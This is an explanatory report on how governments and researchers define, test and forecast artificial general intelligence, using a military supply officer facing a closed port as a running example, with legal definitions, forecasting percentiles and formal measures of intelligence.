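# General AI that outperforms people in complex, changing environments: defining it, testing for it, forecasting it and planning for it

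## What "strong" and "general" AI mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some official and military texts call it strong AI. Governments and companies differ on how capable a system must be to qualify, but they largely agree that AGI means one system that can do many kinds of mental work, including work its makers did not prepare it for. Planners in government and defence are particularly interested in such a system because much of their work takes place in settings that change while they act, with incomplete information and sometimes against an opponent.

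General AI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which equals or exceeds people only at specific tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, written for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) give as examples IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, spam filters and the guidance systems of anti-missile guns. They place AGI on the tier above narrow AI and superintelligence at the top, and suggest reading the tiers as successive generations of technology. That reading made more sense in 2017 than it does now. A current AI model can write software, summarise a treaty and explain a tax rule, so it is not narrow as Deep Blue was, but it still falls short of competent people at a lot of ordinary work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues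 (2026) call this kind of profile jagged and warn that it may stay jagged rather than even out.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive domains. De Spiegeleire and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says it could be a system that does what a human intellect does but much faster, a large collection of lesser intellects that together outperform anything that now exists, or a system that is much smarter than a human.

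### Two claims under one name

In philosophy, "strong AI" is the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Searle (1980) introduced the term in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He did not object to what he called weak AI, the view that the computer is only a powerful tool for studying the mind.

His argument against the strong view is a thought experiment, now known as the Chinese room. Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives certain others, and he identifies all of them purely by shape. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are a story and some questions about it, and the symbols going out are answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.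 He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program does nothing that he does not do, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding. (Searle did not conclude that machines cannot think. He counted brains as machines, and held that they think because of their causal powers and not because of any program.)

Critics answered that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, does understand. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand nothing. *The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a counter-example to the intuition behind this reply. The philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and knows no English. Cole still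 understands English, so the parts' lack of understanding may tell us little about whether the whole understands.

Planners don't need to settle this dispute. Searle assumes in his thought experiment that the answers coming out of the room are as good as a native speaker's, and denies that good output proves understanding. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect machines to outperform people at logistics or intelligence analysis. De Spiegeleire and colleagues therefore prefer a definition based on how well a system acts in the world. Even so, their report shows how easily the two senses can be confused. The main text treats "strong AI" as another name for AGI, while a footnote on the same page says the term most commonly means a machine with consciousness, sentience and mind. A minister who hears that experts doubt strong AI is possible should find out which of the two they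 mean.

### A closed port and a chessboard

Suppose a military supply officer's forces abroad receive most of their fuel, food and spare parts through one port, and one morning the port closes.

The officer does not know how bad the damage is, or whether the stock figures from forward units are a day old or a week old. Textbooks call an environment with hidden information like this partially observable. The same reports could come from several different situations, so the officer can at best assign a probability to each. Delayed feedback adds to the difficulty. A ship that the officer diverts today unloads in two weeks, and until then there is little sign of whether the decision was good. The rules can also change, and a neighbouring country that allowed military freight on its railway on Monday may forbid it on Thursday. There is also an adversary, who turns a sound plan into a bad one by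 noticing the trucks massing at a second harbour and attacking the road that leads out of it.

The officer may also face a situation that nobody has met before. They may have trained for port closures and rail strikes, but never for both at once during a fuel shortage. AI systems have the same difficulty with situations that are absent from their training data. *Agent Design Space*, a textbook section on the design of AI agents, gives the example of a robot that must cope with a baby crawling on a highway, though it has never seen this before.

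An agent also has limited time to think. A rough shipping plan that is ready before the ships sail is more useful than a perfect one that comes too late. The same textbook section gives an example in which an agent's plan improves the longer it computes, but the losses from delay also grow. In that example, the agent does best to act after about 2.5 units of time. If it waits longer than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted at once on its first guess.

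Chess is also hard, but in fewer ways. It has an adaptive opponent, and an early mistake can decide the endgame forty moves later, but it has none of the other difficulties on the officer's list. *Classifying Environments*, a page of teaching material, lists chess as fully observable, deterministic and discrete, meaning that both players see the whole board, a move always has the effect the rules prescribe, and there is a finite set of legal moves. The rules never change during a game, so a program can practise for as long as its makers like under exactly the conditions it will face. The University of Miami's *Environments and Problems*, also course material, puts a real-time military planner near the opposite end, in a setting that is only partly visible, keeps changing, is continuous rather than discrete, and contains antagonistic agents. Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion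 was therefore weak evidence about how a program would perform at the port. For planners, a changing environment is one whose rules, conditions or opponents shift while the system is acting in it.

### Better than whom, at what, and for how much

Suppose a vendor tells the defence ministry that its system outperforms human supply officers. This claim is so incomplete that the missing details could reverse its meaning.

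The ministry first needs to know which tasks the officer's job involves, such as calculating new shipping routes and persuading a harbour master to open a berth at night. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026), Ethan Mollick counts a system as AGI if it matches most experts at most intellectual work that can be done on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, as well as most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

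Definitions also differ in which people the system is compared with. Of those that Sarma and colleagues collect, one uses the typical human in a profession, another a well-educated adult, and a third the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system might beat the average newly trained officer and lose badly to the best logistician in the alliance, and a headline could accurately report either result. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, often do not settle which people a system can outperform. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that many benchmarks measure new models against older models instead of against people. Many also contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test. The three work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When they graded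 models on the group's everyday work, the leading models met about two-thirds of the marking scheme.

Money and time matter just as much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI system deliver the same improvement for the same cost. The AI is better value below that budget and worse value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR calls the human figure very uncertain, and stronger models have appeared since, so the dollar amounts will change. The more useful finding is that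 the same system can be better than people on a small budget and worse on a large one, so a claim that an AI outperforms people is incomplete without the budget.

Finally, the ministry should ask what tools the people in the comparison were allowed to use. An officer with modern planning software is harder to beat than one with a pencil, and one who can consult the vendor's own system may be harder still. De Spiegeleire and colleagues call such teams of people and AI "centaurs". The relevant rival for a military buyer is probably a centaur, because no competent adversary will leave its officers unaided.

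### How present systems work and where they stand

Developers build a current model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers each time it errs. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Alignment training then aims to make it act as its developers and users intend. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of one of its leading models, attributes the model to long work on all three. To turn a model into an agent, developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The model receives a goal, chooses an action such as a search or a command, sees the result and chooses again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. OpenAI says its model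 can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software this way, and that it takes roughly 40 minutes per task on one test of computer use. At the closed port, an agent could read stock reports, query shipping schedules and draft orders. Its training would normally have ended before the port closed, so it would have to learn of the closure through its tools and instructions.

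As of December 2026, the best systems are extremely strong in mathematics and software and uneven elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026). Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The kind of task may partly explain this. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that most tests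 use well-defined, self-contained problems, whereas real work connects to other work and other people, and its goals can shift. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, even by his own limited definition.

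### Reading a forecast in percentiles

A good engineer gives the officer a range of dates for the port's reopening, with probabilities, because nobody can give an exact one. AGI forecasters do the same with years.

Suppose the engineer's 10th percentile is day 4, the 50th is day 10 and the 90th is day 45. This means the port has a one in ten chance of opening by day 4, an even chance of opening by day 10, and a one in ten chance of still being shut after day 45. The 50th percentile is the median, which is not necessarily the most likely single day. This forecast stretches much further on the late side than on the early side, which is common when a few things could go badly wrong. An officer with supplies for 20 days who looks only at the median will feel safe, although the chance that the port is still closed on day 20 is between 10 and 50 percent.

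The odds change as time passes, even without other news. If the port is still shut after day 10, the earlier reopening dates, which held half of the probability, are ruled out. The chance of a closure beyond day 45 then rises from 10 percent to 20 percent, because it is now 10 of the remaining 50 percentage points.

AGI forecasts work the same way, with some complications. Some of the probability may go to AGI never arriving. It is also hard to know how much to trust the forecaster. If engineers have predicted many reopenings, one can check their calibration, meaning whether the things they called 10 percent likely happened about one time in ten. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has no such stock of settled predictions. Surveys add another complication, because the median of many experts' forecasts does not show how much the experts disagree.

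Most of all, forecasters need to state which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when the first system with the capability will exist, and the economist is predicting when it will affect the economy.

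## Choosing a definition that a government can plan with

American defence law has contained a definition of artificial intelligence since 2018. A later act orders the Pentagon to plan for AGI but does not define it, so officials have to choose a definition themselves. Their choice affects what they test for, which forecasts they can use and when their plans take effect. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames in 2024, players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

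### American law, clause by clause

Section 238(g) of the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year lists five kinds of system or technique that count as AI. The first is any system that either performs tasks under "varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight" or can learn from experience and improve when it receives data. The others are systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action; systems designed to think or act like a human; techniques for approximating a cognitive task; and software agents or robots that act rationally to achieve goals.

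The phrase about unpredictable circumstances would fit the supply officer's closed port. But because of the word "or", a system can count as AI without coping with such circumstances. A spam filter that improves as users mark messages qualifies under the second half of the entry. The entry also sets no standard of quality, so a program that reroutes ships after a port closure without supervision counts as AI even if it does the job badly.

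Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a 2026 collection of AI definitions, explains that the Pentagon needed a common vocabulary for planning, budgeting and buying across an enormous bureaucracy. Such a broad definition also lets one senior official oversee very different projects, and it will probably cover techniques not yet invented. But ordinary automation may count as AI too, which encourages "AI washing", relabelling conventional software to win money or prestige. Dalton points out that the law does not specify how much human oversight is "significant". Later federal definitions have borrowed from this one, and he thinks it serves regulators badly because they need more precision than budget officials do.

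In July 2025, Senator Rounds introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), that would create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. The bill defines AGI as AI systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains.

The word "potential" in that definition could cover a system that has not yet matched anybody but might do so with more training or better tools. "Human intelligence" could mean that of a new recruit or that of the best logistician in the alliance. "Most" presumably means more than half, but the bill doesn't list the tasks, and the count depends on whether planning a convoy is one task or twenty. "Cognitive" excludes physical work such as driving the trucks. The contrast with narrow AI was probably meant to help, but it no longer excludes much because current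 models already work across many domains.

Congress passed a similar provision that December without the definition. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The section uses the term AGI four times without defining it, and for "artificial intelligence" it uses the definition in section 238(g). The committee must assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, but it has no legal test for what counts as AGI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes the omission and says AGI is commonly understood as AI that could automate most of the job functions that now require human thinking.

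The omission may matter less than it seems, because the committee's first duty does not depend on the term. The committee must form a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including any that approach or achieve AGI. However, the wording does not make clear what date "existing" refers to. If Congress meant December 2025, the policy already covers any model released since then that is stronger than those available at the time. If it meant the day someone reads the law, the policy covers only future models.

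A more specific proposal followed in June 2026, when Representative Harrigan offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to the following year's defence bill. It would define AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, model autonomy, persuasion, research and development, and self-improvement.

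This list of what could endanger a country is much easier to test against than "most cognitive tasks". A few of its entries are hard to compare with human performance. No human is an expert in model autonomy, as some are in cyber offence, and the nearest equivalent for self-improvement is probably a team of AI researchers. The amendment would also require the Pentagon to maintain internal definitions of several tiers of AGI to guide intelligence collection, purchasing and strategy. Officials could then respond to AI that is only partway to AGI, and could revise an internal definition without waiting for a new act of Congress.

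### Strong AI in Russian and American military writing

The Russian presidential decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), which approved a national strategy, uses strong AI as another name for AGI. Under the decree, weak AI can solve only highly specialised problems, while strong AI can handle many kinds of problem as a person does, and can also think, interact with others and "adapt to changing conditions". Unlike the Rounds bill and the Harrigan amendment, the decree makes adaptation part of the definition.

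Russia's 2019 description of strong AI also includes thinking, which brings back the dispute over Searle's Chinese room. A tester can close a port in the middle of an exercise and see whether the system adapts, but no agreed exercise would show that it thinks. This may be harmless in a strategy that presents strong AI as a complex research problem, but it would be a serious flaw in a text that required officials to act once strong AI had arrived. According to DataGuidance's *Russia*, a decree of February 2024 amended the strategy and added a definition of strong AI, so the 2019 text is now useful mainly as history.

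Stewart's *Strong Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2015) defines strong AI as AI that meets human cognitive capacity. It is a student paper for the US Naval War College and gives only his own views. Stewart wrote that weak AI does well only when either its tasks or its environment is very limited. His example is the computer-controlled enemy in a war game, which may be a tough opponent in the game but would quickly fail among the countless variables of a real conflict.

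Stewart's advice to commanders shows how easily a planner can apply a definition inconsistently. He recommended confronting enemy AI with ill-structured problems, because he expected it to think faster than people but in a more linear way. That is good advice against weak AI as he describes it, but a system that matched human cognitive capacity would handle such problems about as well as a human staff does. A commander who followed the advice against such a system would be counting on a weakness that the definition rules out.

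### Six choices

Researchers have tried to define AGI more exactly than legislators have. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The table compares this definition with the official ones.

| Choice | Rounds bill | Harrigan amendment | Russian strategy, 2019 | Researchers' definition |
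|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Humans, unspecified | Human experts | "A person" | A well-educated adult |
| Breadth | Most cognitive tasks | A wide variety of domains, some of them listed | Various problems | The range of an adult's cognitive abilities |
| Autonomy | Absent | Listed as a domain | Named among the techniques for reaching strong AI | Absent |
| Adaptation | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent |
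| Potential or demonstrated | Potential | Performance | Ability | Ability |
| Cognitive or physical work | Cognitive | Left open | Left open | Cognitive |

The right comparison group depends on what the ministry wants to know. If it wants to know how many clerks it will need in ten years, it should compare the system with a typical clerk. If it is worried about an enemy's planning staff, it should compare the system with the best planners it can find, since the enemy will presumably use its best system.

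Breadth is harder to settle because someone has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues, who use a similar definition, concede that this leaves both "most" and the choice of tasks unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues instead took their list from a theory of human cognition with strong empirical support, which divides general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. They adapted psychological tests to score AI systems on each domain. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 57 percent. This method prevents anyone from adding or dropping domains to suit a new product, but the list comes from the psychology of individuals and was not drawn up with ministries or armies in mind.

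Autonomy is how much a system does without a person choosing its methods or approving its steps. A system can be excellent at mental work and still have little autonomy. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, "Levels of AGI", describes AI progress in levels and gives autonomy a separate axis. This separation is useful at the port, where a model that drafts shipping orders for an officer to sign may plan as well as one that sends the orders itself. The two differ partly because of what the officer permits, so a test result should come with a record of how often people stepped in.

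For defence planners, the most worrying blanks in the table are in the row on adaptation. A system could meet the Rounds bill's definition by doing well on thousands of tasks whose rules never change, and then fail when the port closes. Top-human-expert-dominating AI, a definition used by forecasters, is better on this point. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, such a system must match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, expressly including adapting to new situations and learning new skills.

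If a government defines general AI by a system's potential, it gets early warning, but the definition is almost impossible to check. Demonstrated performance can be checked, but only once the system exists. An intelligence service that watches foreign laboratories might reasonably prefer a definition based on potential, while a purchasing office should pay only for demonstrated performance.

The last choice is whether to include physical work as well as cognitive work, which is easy to overlook when the system is software. Section 238(g) covers robots and physical action, but the Rounds bill does not, so a machine could be AGI under the bill and still need people to operate the cranes. That limit is sensible for buying a planning system, but misleading if the ministry wants to know how many dock workers it can do without.

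### One model, four answers

Claude Fable 5.2 and the spam filter both count as AI under section 238(g). Whether Claude Fable 5.2 is also AGI depends on which of the four definitions in the table a government adopts.

Under the Rounds bill the answer is probably yes. A model that can manage other agents while they build an operating system is hardly narrow. The bill requires only the potential to match people across most cognitive tasks, and a sceptic would find it difficult to prove that the model lacks this potential, even by citing its failures at ordinary work.

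Fable 5.2 probably does not meet the Harrigan amendment's definition. The amendment lists research and development among its domains, and the model fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. If a system must reach expert level in every listed domain, one clear failure rules it out. Epoch's work is only one kind of research, though, and the model might do better in another. A government might have to test several of the other domains, such as biological weapons and cyber offence, in secret.

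Under *A Definition of AGI*, the likely answer is "not yet", though with less confidence than under the Harrigan amendment. The Epoch result doesn't settle the matter, because a well-educated adult is a lower bar than a specialist employee, and neither does GPT-5's 57 percent, because Fable 5.2 is a later and stronger model. The domain to check first is long-term memory, which Sarma and colleagues identify as a critical weakness of the models scored in 2025. A supply officer remembers for years which harbour master kept a promise. A model that carries such experience forward only through notes and tools may lose marks in this domain, even if it is very good at mathematics.

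The 2019 Russian definition does not settle whether Fable 5.2 qualifies. Fable 5.2 solves various problems and interacts with people, but there is no way to establish that it thinks. It can also learn through its tools that a port has closed, although the strategy does not specify how much change a system must cope with, or how well.

These disagreements would matter in practice if a law attached duties to the arrival of AGI. If an official had to notify parliament when AGI arrived, the notice might already be overdue under the Rounds definition but not yet due under Harrigan's.

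### Existence, deployment and transformation

Officials who agree on a definition may still disagree about when to act. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages in the arrival of a capability.

The capability exists as soon as any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. At this stage, a developer might have a model that plans supply better than a ministry's whole staff, and the ministry might not know. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

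Security policy should respond to a capability as soon as it exists. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern whether or not anyone can buy it. Governments therefore need access to the strongest models before release, and staff who can test them. Sarma and colleagues add that a capability shown in a test does not always change the balance between attackers and defenders, because an attacker may face practical obstacles that the test leaves out.

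Deployment raises questions about command. Section 1535, for example, requires the Pentagon's committee to consider how commanders will oversee AI and how people will be able to override it. Officials can draft answers early, but those answers depend heavily on how units use the system. Labour and education policy can usually wait for evidence of economic effects. Support for research, skilled people and computing infrastructure should not wait for any of the stages, because all three take years to build up.

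The time between the stages is uncertain. American manufacturers began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might even help speed up its own deployment. But a developer may keep a model to itself for legal or strategic reasons, and the capability would then exist for some time with little visible sign of it.

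Some definitions refer to a particular stage without making this obvious. Transformative AI, a term common in forecasting, means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An economics ministry could plan with that definition, but a biosecurity agency that waited for AI to meet it would act far too late.

Governments sometimes avoid the problem by regulating an input, usually the amount of computation used to train a model, which officials can observe more easily than intelligence. But computation is a crude guide, because the same amount can produce models of different ability, and a developer can stay just below the limit. Sarma and colleagues would use this measure only as a supplement.

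### The objection from uneven abilities

Some AI researchers think these definitions describe something that does not exist. They argue that AI abilities are uneven and may stay so. For example, a system can write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning. If there is no single quantity called general intelligence that rises over time, then no level of it can count as AGI, and the question of when AGI will arrive is confused.

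Combining scores into an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, two systems might be tested in ten equally weighted domains. One scores 90 percent in every domain, and the other scores 100 percent in nine and zero in long-term memory. Both average 90 percent. The first might make a decent supply officer, but the second would forget within days that a railway had closed.

Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition of AGI can be coherent even if a system's abilities are uneven. If AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, the threshold is clear, because a system that falls short on any task is not AGI. They accept that progress towards that threshold is hard to interpret. A system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20 percent.

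At the port, the remaining 20 percent might be persuading harbour masters to open a berth at night, which an officer could do by telephone while the system handled everything else. Or it might be recognising that the enemy has falsified the stock reports. The other 80 percent would then be worth very little, because every plan would rest on false figures.

The reply is sound, but it defends only an all-tasks definition, which few governments use. The Rounds bill refers to "most" cognitive tasks and the Harrigan amendment to a "wide variety" of domains. With wording like this, somebody still has to decide which tasks matter and how much, and the critics say nobody has agreed on that. An all-tasks definition also has a drawback for planners, because AI systems would meet it later than any other definition. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology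 or persuasion may appear before AGI under any definition. A government that waited for a system that could do every task would have a clear threshold, but the first emergency would probably come long before any system reached it.

The critics are therefore right that AGI makes a poor single trigger for action, but that is no reason for governments to stop planning for it. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls the threshold unknown and "potentially unknowable", yet argues that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries whether or not anyone can tell when a company has crossed it. Sarma and colleagues conclude from the critics' objection that forecasters and planners should state exactly what they are predicting and track several capabilities separately.

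The ministry might set its own threshold for supply planning. A system would reach it by producing plans at least as good as those of a trained supply staff across an agreed list of tasks, given the same information, tools, time and budget. The tests would be unannounced exercises in which routes close, rules change and an opponent responds. Biological and cyber capabilities would need separate thresholds, because they could become dangerous while the system was still very poor at logistics.

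Such a definition would be too narrow for a national strategy and would make published forecasts harder to use. A forecaster who gives a median year for AGI is usually predicting something much broader than success at the port, so the ministry would have to judge whether its own threshold is likely to be met earlier or later.

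## What a system needs when its surroundings change

With a threshold for supply planning, the ministry can tell when a system has passed, but not which abilities it needs to pass. Researchers have proposed three formal accounts of intelligence that help identify those abilities, because all three concern coping with situations that nobody prepared the agent for.

### Three formal accounts

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". De Spiegeleire and colleagues quote the same wording at the start of their defence study. Legg and Hutter then turn it into a formula:

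Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ is the agent's universal intelligence. The agent, π, is a rule that picks the next action based on everything observed and done so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward based on the same history. A reward is a number showing how well things are going, such as a point for each shipment that arrives. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. E contains every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This includes ports whose rules change partway through, because the change is part of the environment's description.

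K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one-millionth. A perfect score in the second therefore adds about as much as a score of 0.001 in the first. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that look for the simplest explanation. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated polynomial fits all four numbers and continues with 58.

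Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess but little anywhere else, so a crude program that records which actions have earned a reward would beat it.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because E is infinite and K is not computable. A search can keep finding shorter descriptions of an environment, but proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

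*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the preference for simplicity. Defence planners also have reason to distrust that preference, because an opponent hiding an attack will try to make the innocent explanation look simpler. A real war would also take an enormous number of bits to describe, so it would count for almost nothing in the sum.

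Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, its amount of practice, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Suppose an officer plans well after three port closures and a program needs ten thousand simulated ones to plan equally well. The officer is more intelligent by this definition, provided that both began with similar knowledge. That condition is hard to meet, because the officer has decades of experience and the program may have been trained on much of the internet. Chollet therefore proposes test tasks that require only the knowledge people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, goals, small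 numbers and geometry.

He also denies that any intelligence is universal. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore criticises Legg and Hutter for seeking a single absolute scale, and would instead measure machines on the range of tasks that matter to people. This suits a ministry, which has to name its tasks anyway. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning is all there is to intelligence. A buyer may also not care how efficiently a system learned if closures are cheap to simulate and the next real one resembles the simulations, but efficiency matters when the next one is different.

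*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that a system under these conditions has limited memory and processing time, is open to tasks it has no ready method for, and works in real time, so one task may interrupt another. Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has none of these limits. It weighs every possible environment and future before each action, which would take unlimited computation.

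Wang's "adaptation" refers more to effort than to outcome, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). A system can make the best possible use of what it has and still fail. Legg and Hutter illustrate a similar point with a game in which a questioner hands over a $10 note each time the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is the sensible answer, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it. A dim player who says no survives by luck. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, argues that success should count for slightly more than it does in Wang's definition. A ministry should probably record both the quality of each decision and its result, because losing a convoy after a sound decision calls for a different remedy from losing one after a foolish one.

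For the port, these accounts suggest the system needs eight abilities. It must estimate the situation from partial data, notice when the situation changes, predict the effects of actions, learn from few examples, keep what it learns, plan over long periods, resist deception, and act in the physical world or direct those who do.

### Estimating the situation from partial data

The officer is initially 70 percent sure that a forward depot is full. Full depots report "full" 90 percent of the time, and depleted depots do so 30 percent of the time because their figures are old. A report of "full" raises the probability to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09), or 87.5 percent. A second report copied from the same stock sheet should not raise it further.

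Current models do this kind of work mainly in their context window, the text they can take in at once, which can hold old reports alongside new ones. They can also use tools to fetch fresh data or run a calculation. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 90 radio scans, one after another, and asked them to map the occupied channels. Transmitters could fall silent for long periods, so an agent that looked only at the latest scan would miss some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did clearly better with the history of earlier scans than without it. But it learned almost nothing from a series of epidemiological studies, apparently because it was misled by spurious correlations, which are also common in supply records.

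### Noticing that the situation has changed

Two routes lead inland from the second harbour. Deliveries succeed 90 percent of the time on route A and 60 percent of the time on route B. One night the success rate on A falls to 20 percent, perhaps because the enemy has found it. Nobody tells the agent, which uses whichever route has the better record.

If the agent averages all its trips on A and has already had 90 successes in 100 trips, then after n more trips it will have seen about 90 + 0.2n successes in 100 + n trips. The average falls below 60 percent only when n is greater than 75, so the agent needs 76 more trips before it prefers B. Over those trips it makes about 30 fewer deliveries than it would have made on B, or 0.4 fewer per trip.

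An agent that averages only its last ten trips reacts much faster. Each new trip replaces an old one, and the expected number of successes in the ten starts at 9 and falls by 0.7 with each trip. It drops below 6 after five trips, by which time the agent has lost about two deliveries.

| Trips the agent averages | Further trips before it prefers B | Deliveries lost | Chance that the record wrongly favours B when A is still sound |
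|---|---|---|---|
| All, starting with 100 | 76 | About 30 | Practically zero |
| Last 10 | 5 | About 2 | About 1 in 600 |
| Last 3 | 2 | About 1 | About 1 in 36 |

The last column gives the chance at any one moment, so an agent with a short memory will raise false alarms sooner or later. Each trip it then makes on B loses an average of 0.3 of a delivery. It also stops collecting results from A, so it won't discover its mistake unless it occasionally tries A again. The best memory length depends on how often routes really change, which the agent usually doesn't know.

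Agents built on language models make both kinds of error. In another of the tests by Asawa and colleagues, agents answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, and halfway through the researchers renamed tables and reformatted columns. Agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Across all the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying old lessons into a new phase but slower to take in new information, like the agent that averages all its trips. GPT-5.4 with its full history learned within each phase but lost most of the benefit when the phase changed. Stronger models released since then may do better.

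### Predicting what an action will do

An officer who hears that the bridge on route A has collapsed can abandon the route without waiting for trips to fail, because the officer knows why the route used to work and can infer what the loss of the bridge means. A world model is a representation that supports such inferences by predicting what is likely to happen next, given a situation and an action.

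Language models acquire whatever world model they have largely as a by-product of learning to predict text. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks this is not enough. According to Sarma and colleagues, he believes that models that generate text piece by piece lack world models, sensory grounding and the ability to plan. He proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, a design that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it. Such a system might predict that the queue at the harbour will double without predicting what each truck will look like.

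LeCun developed part of the argument with Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik in a March 2026 paper, summarised in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. A system that learns only by watching may discover that fuel shortages and rail closures occur together, but it cannot tell which causes which. A system that learns by acting can find out, but it needs a huge number of attempts. The three researchers propose combining both ways of learning, with a controller that selects how to learn at each moment.

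GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, which requires exploring unfamiliar environments. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have no usable world model. But as Asawa and colleagues point out, ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system acquires skills within an environment. A high score is weaker evidence that the system will notice when an environment it has already learned starts behaving differently.

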